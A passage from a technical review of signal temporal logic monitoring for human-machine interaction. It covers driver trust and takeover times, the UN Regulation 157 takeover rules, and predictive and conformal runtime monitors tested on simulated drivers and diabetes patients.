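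These formulas detect patterns rather than state requirements, so a participant whose trust stays the same after a missing alarm has not violated anything. A deadline requirement, G(trigger → F[0,d] response), fails if any trigger gets no response within time d. The formula above holds if trust falls after just one hazard, so the same trial can count in both columns. With missing alarms, trust must have both fallen and risen in at least 14 of the 76 trials.

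The percentages also count trials in which trust fell at least once, and some trials had more chances for this than others. Trust could fall at any of four hazards in a trial with missing alarms, but only once after the false alarm in a trial with a false alarm. If every hazard had the same independent chance p of lowering trust, the share of trials with at least one fall would be 1 − (1 − p)⁴. The 67.1% for missing alarms then corresponds to about 24% per hazard, and the 51.3% for working alarms to about 16%. False alarms lowered trust in 25% of cases, so a single false alarm may have lowered trust about as often as a single missing one, despite the apparent large difference in the table. Independence is a rough assumption, since a participant who has just lowered their trust may be less likely to do so again.

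Takeovers could also distort the counts. Switching to manual driving sets trust to 0, which looks like a fall in trust, and switching back looks like a rise. Sheng and colleagues do not report whether they excluded these changes. Adding G[0,10](automated driving) to the formula would exclude most of them.

They did include such a condition when they examined quiet periods:

F(G[0,30] no event ∧ G[0,30] automated driving ∧ F[15,16] trust rises).

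The window from 15 to 16 seconds places the change at least 15 seconds after the last event and at least 14 seconds before the next. Trust rose in 31% of the 275 trials with a quiet period this long and fell in 19%. Participants seem to have gained trust when the car drove without incident.

A conventional statistical analysis that does not use these counts also supports the main finding about missing alarms. Average trust was 3.18 in trials with missing alarms and 3.51 in trials where all alarms worked and none was false, a statistically significant difference. Weather and the option of manual driving had no significant effect. However, most participants were engineering students, and older or less technical drivers may judge a missing alarm differently.

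### Reaction bounds for four people

Sheng and colleagues replaced the assumed ten-second limit in the formulas with individual bounds learned by TeLEx. The table gives these bounds in seconds for four participants.

| Participant | Trust fell, early false alarm | Trust fell, late false alarm | Trust rose, early false alarm | Trust rose, late false alarm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
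| B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| C | 2.7 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 6.3 |

Participant A seems much faster than C and D, but the researchers warn that the values may be inaccurate because they come from only 25 trials. Each trial contained one false alarm and could contribute to at most two of the 16 bounds, one for a fall and one for a rise, so the average bound is based on about three trials at most. Since each bound reflects the slowest example, the last column does not show average reaction times.

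The method also excluded slow reactions, because a trial counted only if it satisfied the ten-second formula. A participant who usually pressed the button after 12 seconds would have no bound. These times measure when people reported a change of mind, which could be well before or after they were ready to steer.

### What the UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads such as motorways. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must escalate the request within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. Only a severe failure justifies starting the manoeuvre sooner. In STL, the two time limits become

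G(request starts → F[0,4](request escalated or request over))

G(request starts → G[0,10)(manoeuvre starts → severe failure)).

The request ends when the driver switches the system off or the manoeuvre starts. In the takeover recording with the automation signal added, the system switches off exactly four seconds after the request, so the car satisfies the first formula even if it never escalates.

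These four seconds limit how long the car may wait before it strengthens its warning, so they differ from the deadline in the takeover example. Both formulas constrain the car and set no deadline for the driver, so a driver who responds after 12 seconds violates neither, although the car may already be braking by then. The regulation leaves rules about drivers' behaviour to traffic law.

It also sets no latest time for starting the manoeuvre in general. The formula

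G(request starts → F(system off or manoeuvre starts))

has no time bound, so no finite recording could refute it. For planned events, such as a motorway exit, another clause supplies a limit: the car must make the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At a constant 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. A car that behaves this way has to make its request about 520 metres, or 19 seconds, in advance.

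The regulation defines the driver's response by a combination of signals. During a request, a driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control or by meeting the condition

holding the wheel ∧ (steering or braking or accelerating or attentive).

"Attentive" means that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or has their head directed mainly towards the driving task. A driver who grips the wheel while reading a phone would not meet the condition. The regulation does not specify a steering torque. The manufacturer chooses a threshold of force and duration and has to justify it, so it would need evidence for a value such as 2 N·m.

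The car must also check beforehand that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls, must have occurred in the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must make a takeover request:

G(H[0,15] warning on → request on).

A driver who fell asleep just after giving both signs could therefore go 30 seconds without a prompt and 45 seconds without a takeover request. Manufacturers may use shorter times.

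These numbers come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a later supplement as adopted, so an engineer writing a monitor should check the numbers against the latest consolidated text.

The UN adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It will not bind participating countries that object or opt out, as an official notice from the United Nations (2026) states. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) indicate that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. This leaves manufacturers to justify more of the numbers in a formula themselves.

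### How long drivers take

UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)* describes a German insurers' study in which 60 people aged 20 to 76 took over from automation in a simulator. After a very distracting drive, 90% had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched the system off within 7 to 8. The first glances at the mirror and the speedometer came after 12 to 15 seconds, and UDV treats these as signs that drivers understood the situation.

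Ten seconds was therefore enough for at least 90% of these drivers to switch off the automation, but not always enough for them to check the traffic around them. At least a tenth of them would have missed a four-second deadline for gripping the wheel. UDV notes that drivers could take less time if they did not have to put down a phone or tablet. This supports a clause in the UN regulation requiring the car's own screens to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the request starts.

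Other studies report very different times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites a meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues in which studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers from manufacturers' road tests, the average was 1.14 seconds, perhaps because test drivers were already watching the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

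Averages are a poor basis for a deadline because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, also cited in the review, drivers who had been reading took over after an average of 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 seconds if they were old, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.84. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities with such a tail, the share of drivers who miss a deadline is roughly as follows:

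| Deadline | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 33% | 50% |
| 7 s | 5% | 8% |
| 10 s | 1% | 1% |

Körber and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between younger and older drivers, but denser traffic slowed both groups. Among young drivers without another task, the average response time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

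*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that experiments most often give drivers seven seconds to take over control, and that Mercedes-Benz gives them ten. Allowing more time has drawbacks because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The right allowance also depends on speed. One experiment in the review found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

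The time allowed for a takeover also affects how quickly drivers respond. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers five seconds before the car reached the limit of its abilities, they took over after an average of 2.10 seconds, compared with 2.89 seconds when they had seven. A deadline learned from recorded takeovers therefore partly reflects the time the experimenters allowed, and drivers may respond differently once the car uses the learned deadline.

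*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* proposes an adaptive allowance equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies it compares, takeovers took an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended allowances left another 6 seconds on top. The time bounds in an STL formula are fixed numbers, so F[0,d] cannot use a different d for each request. An engineer can instead record the allowance and the time since the request as extra signals:

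G(request unanswered → time since request ≤ allowance).

If the yes/no trigger is held fixed, the robustness of this formula is the smallest number of seconds left while the request is unanswered. But the monitor depends on the program that sets the allowance. If that program wrongly predicts a fast response, it sets an unrealistic deadline and the driver misses it.

### Why a fast reaction can be a poor one

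The UDV study shows that drivers can switch off the automation several seconds before they look in the mirror. If a driver then changes lane to avoid an obstacle, the formula G(request starts → F[0,8] system off) is satisfied even if another car is alongside. Short time allowances make this more likely because they lead to faster takeovers but also to overreactions and poorer control.

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, measured speed and quality separately for DeepTake, a system that predicts how drivers will take over. Takeover time ended when the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel. Quality depended on how far the car then moved sideways to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Less than 3.5 metres meant that the car had stayed in the blocked lane, 3.5 to 7 metres was a safe move of one lane, and more than 7 was too far. Suppose the car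 would reach the obstacle 7 seconds after the request and the recording continues for another 8. The quality requirement could then be

G(request starts → (F[0,7] deviation ≥ 3.5 ∧ G[0,15] deviation ≤ 7)).

A driver who presses the buttons after one second but swerves 9 metres meets a four-second deadline and violates the manoeuvre requirement by 2 metres. A driver who presses them after five seconds and then moves over by 5 metres misses the deadline but satisfies the manoeuvre requirement with a robustness of 1.5 metres. Joining the two requirements with "and" would fail both drivers, so separate verdicts are more informative.

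Drivers can achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, which the review describes as unnatural and uncomfortable. Researchers nevertheless often treat a long minimum as a sign of a good takeover. A limit on deceleration would detect abrupt braking, though it would need an exception for real emergencies. A crash after a takeover was also not necessarily caused by the takeover. In the UDV study, collisions and critical situations were about as common among people who had driven manually throughout as among those who had taken over.

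A further difficulty is that many drivers intervene without any request, especially at Level 2. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* therefore measures time backwards from the moment when the automation disengages. The corresponding formula uses a past-time operator:

G(automation disengages → O[0,2] driver steers or brakes).

The two seconds are only an example. This formula shows whether the driver acted shortly before the system switched off, but not how long they took to notice the danger. Measuring that would require a signal marking when the danger became visible, which an ordinary car does not record.

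### Handovers between people and robots

The trust study appears to be one of the few to apply STL to recordings of real people in a car. It had 19 participants and did not test whether any of them met a takeover deadline. Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from research that does not use STL, so the takeover formulas above are translations of that research into STL, and the experimenters did not test them.

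Work on robots that hand objects to people is closely related, but mostly uses STL to plan the robot's actions. In *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration*, Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2023) plan the flight of a drone that brings tools to workers on power lines. Their formula requires the drone to avoid obstacles, visit the workers within a maximum time and never approach anyone from behind. The planner looks for the path with the highest robustness, measured with the averages that Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced.

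Silano and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation and represented each worker as a fixed region of space. A separate controller would handle the handover of the tool to the worker, so the formula does not cover the worker's reaction. They also cite a handover controller that other researchers generated from STL requirements, with formal guarantees on the timing of each phase, from approaching the person to transferring the object.

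Such guarantees depend on the person. Silano and colleagues say that their drone will meet its time limits as long as human behaviour allows it. Written as a formula, this is an implication such as

G[0,60] worker in position → F[0,60] tool delivered.

If the worker steps away for a moment, the drone meets this requirement vacuously, even if it never arrives.

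## Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor can report that the driver in the takeover recording has missed a three-second deadline only after the deadline passes. By then, a car at 30 metres per second has travelled 90 metres since the request. A warning that leaves time to act must therefore rely on a prediction of the rest of the trace.

A predictive monitor adds predicted samples to the recorded ones until the trace is long enough for the formula, then computes the robustness as usual. At 4 seconds, the driver's torque is 0.5 N·m, up from 0.2 N·m one second earlier. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 0.8 N·m at 5 seconds and 1.1 N·m at 6 seconds. The predicted robustness is therefore −1.2 N·m for the three-second deadline and −0.9 N·m for the four-second one. The warning about the three-second deadline is correct and comes one second before the deadline. The warning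 about the four-second deadline is a false alarm, because the driver reaches 2.6 N·m at 6 seconds. A single predicted value does not include an estimate of its error.

### From a band of predictions to an interval

Signal temporal logic with uncertainty (STL-U) replaces the single predicted value with a band of likely values. Meiyi Ma and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to check whether all or only some of the traces in the band satisfy a formula. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) added a robustness measure.

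They run a neural network 30 times on the same recent data. Each run randomly switches off some of the network's connections, so the predictions differ. From the mean and spread of the 30 predictions, the program calculates a 95% band for each future moment. Every part of the formula then gets a worst and a best robustness:

| Formula | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | smallest margin in the band | largest margin in the band |
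| ¬φ | minus the best case of φ | minus the worst case of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | smaller of the two worst cases | smaller of the two best cases |
| G[a,b] φ | smallest worst case in the window | smallest best case in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | largest worst case in the window | largest best case in the window |

"Until" combines these minima and maxima as it does in ordinary robustness.

Suppose that at 4 seconds the network predicts a torque of 0.6 to 1.6 N·m at 5 seconds and 1.0 to 2.8 N·m at 6 seconds. The margins for torque ≥ 2 are then [−1.4, −0.4] and [−1.0, 0.8]. With the three-second deadline, the result is [−1.4, −0.4], so the monitor can warn of a violation one second early. With the four-second deadline, the result is [−1.0, 0.8], so the outcome is still open and the monitor avoids the false alarm. Without a prediction, the interval at this point was [−1.5, 8].

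Dong and colleagues' example is a person with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL. At first the whole predicted range is above 70. Later it runs from 60 to 80, a margin of −10 to +10, and at the end of the window it runs from 40 to 65, a margin of −30 to −5. The "always" operator takes the smallest worst-case margin and the smallest best-case margin across the window, so the result is [−30, −5]. Even in the best case, glucose falls 5 mg/dL below the limit. If the window had ended while the range was still 60 to 80, the result would have been [−10, 10].

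The 95% applies to each moment separately. If the errors at ten future moments were independent, the whole trace would stay inside the band only about 60% of the time. Real prediction errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so the figure is probably higher, but the method does not guarantee it. The band is also based on the network's estimate of its uncertainty, and it can be too narrow.

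The width of the band depends partly on how many connections the runs switch off. Choosing this setting by accuracy alone favours wide bands, since a wide band nearly always contains the true value. Dong and colleagues instead reward settings that give the correct verdict by a large margin, and penalise them when the true values fall outside the band. For simulated adults, this raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.93.

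### Warnings for simulated patients

Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on 30 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical experiments. The network predicted the next 30 minutes of blood glucose from the previous 30. They compared their monitor with one that checked only the mean of the band.

| Patients | Average warning, mean only | Average warning, band | F1, mean only | F1, band |
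|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Caution partly explains the longer warning times, because a monitor that reacts to the worst case will warn earlier than one that reacts to the mean, however good the prediction is. A monitor that warned constantly would achieve the full 30 minutes, but its false alarms would lower its F1 score. The F1 score fell for adolescents, which Dong and colleagues attribute to this group's more variable glucose levels.

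They then used the predictions to control an insulin pump. If the worst-case prediction was more than 20 mg/dL below the lower limit, the pump stopped its steady supply of insulin. For smaller predicted violations, it reduced the supply by a fifth. Over a simulated week, the average number of hazards (episodes of glucose that was too low or too high) fell in all three groups, but the drop was statistically significant only for adults. With ten patients per group, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The share of time in the healthy range rose significantly in every group, for example from 63.6% to 74.8% for children.

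Some of this improvement may come from the timing of the insulin dose rather than from the predictions. The new controller could give the mealtime dose before the meal, while the old one gave it at the start. Earlier research had found that dosing 15 to 30 minutes before a meal improves glucose control.

### Warnings for simulated drivers

The appendix to the paper applies the same method to a car that follows another along a straight road in the CARLA simulator. To avoid hard braking and sudden acceleration, acceleration must always stay between −6 and 6 m/s². The drivers were two of the simulator's programs, one cautious and one aggressive. Neither study had human participants, although the title mentions "human-machine interaction".

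The network predicted two seconds ahead from the previous three.

| | Cautious, before | Cautious, after | Aggressive, before | Aggressive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning | 0.13 s | 1.70 s | 0.45 s | 1.50 s |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Average number of hazards | 4.88 | 0.51 | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| Average following distance | 14.5 m | 20.0 m | 12.6 m | 20.3 m |
| Average speed | 4.46 m/s | 4.40 m/s | 4.67 m/s | 4.36 m/s |

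In the first two rows, "before" means a monitor that checks only the mean prediction, and in the others it means the original controller.

These drivers behaved very differently from people. More than 82% of the five-second segments contained a violation, at average speeds of about 16 km/h. The new controller also limited the throttle and brake to 60% of their range even when the monitor predicted no violation, and this limit alone would prevent many sharp accelerations. Dong and colleagues did not test the limit without the predictions. They also did not report collisions, although a car limited to 60% of its braking range could fail to stop in an emergency.

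A warning of 1.5 to 1.7 seconds is enough for software to adjust the throttle. It would usually come too late for a handover, because drivers in the meta-analysis of takeover studies took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control.

### A guarantee on the prediction error

Conformal prediction bounds a predictor's error by ranking its errors on recordings not used in its training, much as Kapoor and colleagues rank distances to choose a threshold. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to robustness.

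Suppose a carmaker has 99 such recordings of takeovers. For each one, a program predicts the robustness two seconds after the request and later subtracts the actual robustness. A positive error means the prediction was too optimistic. The program sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, which might be 0.4 N·m. If the next takeover comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than 0.4 N·m. A predicted robustness of 0.7 N·m then gives a lower bound of 0.3 N·m, and the monitor can report that the driver will meet the deadline. If the prediction is 0.2 N·m, the lower bound is −0.2 N·m, and the monitor cannot report that the driver will meet it.

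In general, for k recordings and a permitted failure rate δ, the program uses the error with rank

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A failure rate of 5% requires at least 19 recordings. The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a poor one produces large errors and therefore a bound too low to be useful.

Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method. Their indirect method bounds the prediction error for every future state and then computes the worst robustness possible within those bounds. This shows which part of the formula is at risk, but it divides the permitted failure rate among all the future steps. For 200 steps and an overall rate of 5%, the bound at each step may fail only 0.025% of the time, and guaranteeing that rate requires at least 3,999 recordings.

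They tested the direct method on two neural network controllers that steered a car through a long left turn in CARLA. One requirement limited the distance from the lane's centre to 2.25. The other was a deadline requirement, with c as the distance from the centre:

G[10,∞)(|c| ≥ 1.25 → F[0,5] G[0,5] |c| ≤ 1.25).

With 200 calibration recordings and a target of 95%, the bound on the lane limit held in 95 of 100 test drives for each controller. On the deadline requirement, it held in 98 drives for one controller and 92 for the other, and 92 is within the range expected by chance.

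The 95% guarantee is an average over all drives. Suppose the driver misses a takeover deadline in 40 of 1,000 drives, and the monitor's bound is correct in every drive except those 40. The bound is then correct in 96% of drives, which satisfies the guarantee, but the monitor has missed every violation.

Rare behaviour can be hidden in the same way. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at a junction that would be safe turning left or right but would violate the requirement going straight on. A single interval for all three manoeuvres would be wide and uninformative. The paper's method generates many possible futures, sorts them by manoeuvre and calibrates an interval for each, so that good predictions for common manoeuvres cannot make up for bad ones for a rare manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre needs its own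 calibration recordings, which are hardest to collect for rare manoeuvres.

Lindemann and colleagues also fix the moment of prediction in advance, whereas a monitor that issues a new bound ten times per second has many more chances to be wrong during a drive. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) defines a stronger guarantee that covers every moment of a drive at once. Its monitors estimate distances and speeds from camera images and check formulas about the past, so the uncertainty is about what the camera shows, not what will happen next. On real driving data from Waymo, the monitors achieved the guaranteed coverage.

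### When people behave unlike the training data

The ranking argument fails if the next driver differs systematically from the recorded ones. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over responded faster than drivers given seven, so errors measured with one time limit may not apply to the other. Early warnings from the monitor can also change how drivers respond, and recordings from cars without such warnings do not show this change.

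STL-U is vulnerable too, because a network can make a confident prediction about a kind of driver absent from its training data. Dong and colleagues trained one network for the cautious program and another for the aggressive one, and tested each on the type it was trained on. A real car would first have to identify its driver's type.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, allow for a limited change. One of their measures of change is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If it is at most ε, the program uses the error with rank

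⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With 99 recordings, a failure rate of 5% and ε = 0.03, the bound is the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If ε is 0.05 or more, no number of recordings gives a finite bound.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot arm near a person who changes their behaviour, but their experiment changed only the starting position of a box, by about one centimetre along each of two axes. They estimated a shift of 0.051 for the direct method and allowed a failure rate of 20%. If they had allowed only 5%, even this one-centimetre change would have been too large. They also needed recordings from the new conditions to estimate the shift, but a carmaker has none before the first drivers use a new system.

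Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use a small set of recordings from the new conditions to give more weight to the old recordings that resemble them. This corrects for a change in the mix of situations, such as more night driving, but not for drivers who respond differently in the same situation.

### What the car can still do

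The monitor that Wang, Yu and colleagues built from a system's equations of motion cannot handle nested formulas. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) extends the approach to them. Its monitor reports "violated" when no sequence of control inputs can still satisfy the formula, and "feasible" otherwise.

One of their examples is a heated room with the requirement

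G[0,10] F[0,5] (20 ≤ temperature ≤ 25),

where time is in minutes. At full heating, a temperature of x °C becomes 0.86x + 4.4 one minute later. From 12 °C, the room reaches 14.7, 17.1, 19.1 and then 20.8 °C, so it needs four minutes. If only three remain, the monitor reports a violation immediately.

With nested formulas, the states from which the formula can still be satisfied also depend on which conditions the trace has already met. A program therefore works backwards from the end of the task and stores a separate set of states for each relevant history. During operation, the monitor only checks whether the current state is in the set for the history so far. This is fast, but calculating the sets in advance is difficult for complex systems and long tasks.

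Han and colleagues prove that the monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations, which is stronger than a 95% guarantee. The proof assumes an exact model, and "feasible" means only that a violation can still be avoided. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 26 metres the monitor reports "feasible" even if the driver is asleep. At 24 metres it reports "violated", and braking can then only make the crash less severe. To prevent the crash, the car has to act before it leaves the feasible set.

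This method suits the takeover even less, because a driver can almost always physically grab the wheel in the last fraction of a second. The monitor would therefore report "feasible" until just before the deadline. A statistical prediction relies on what drivers usually do, so it can warn earlier but fails when a driver does something else.

### Readable warnings from a car's own sensors

A requirement may use quantities that the car cannot measure reliably, such as the true distance to another vehicle. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn a second STL formula that uses only signals available in the car to predict whether the original requirement will fail.

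The program learns from many simulated drives, each labelled safe or unsafe according to the true distances. After labelling, the last 100 simulation steps are removed, so the program has to learn from what happened earlier. It tries short formulas, changes parts of them at random and keeps those that separate safe from unsafe drives well. Because unsafe drives are rare, a formula that labels everything safe could be right 95% of the time, so the program heavily penalises any formula that misclassifies more than 70% of either group. The monitor uses ten formulas, each learned from 200 drives. It adds up their robustness values and warns if the sum is not positive.

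In one study, an automated car follows a black car and may mistake a dark roadside box for it. In the other, the car has to change lanes to avoid hitting traffic cones. Both studies used simulated drives, 2,000 for training and 400 for testing.

| | Following a car | Traffic cones |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | G(5 < distance < 15) | G(distance > 0.75) |
| Unsafe drives in the data | about 15% | about 5% |
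| Unsafe drives detected (recall) | 77% | 96% |
| Correct share of warnings (precision) | 95% | 81% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Best F1 of three earlier methods | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The earlier methods did badly because they labelled nearly every drive safe. For the cones, this gave them an accuracy of 94%, slightly above the new method's 93%. These figures are averages over ten repetitions of the learning process. The new method missed almost no violations, so nearly all its errors were false alarms, and an accuracy of 93% implies about as many of these as correct warnings overall. Its precision averaged 81%, so some repetitions must have had far lower precision than that.

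Learning ten formulas took 16 hours for the car-following study and 1.3 hours for the cones, but evaluating them during a drive is fast. The formulas are also much shorter than the decision trees of an earlier method, which had between 30 and 200 nodes. One of those for car following is

F[321,∞) G(black pixels < 37.6).

Nesterini and colleagues read this as a limit on black pixels in the camera image after step 321, which would mean that the car is not too close to a black object. On a long enough recording, however, "eventually always" depends only on the last sample, just as "always eventually" does. The formula therefore checks only the last image and can be satisfied even if the car was much too close at earlier times. The example formula for the cones simplifies to "always eventually" and has the same weakness. Nesterini and colleagues plan to test how well other people understand such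 formulas.

The test was also easier than monitoring a real drive, because each recording stopped exactly 100 steps before the end of the drive, which in an unsafe drive could be just before a crash. On the road, the monitor would have to make a prediction at every step, whether or not a crash was approaching, and could raise many more false alarms.
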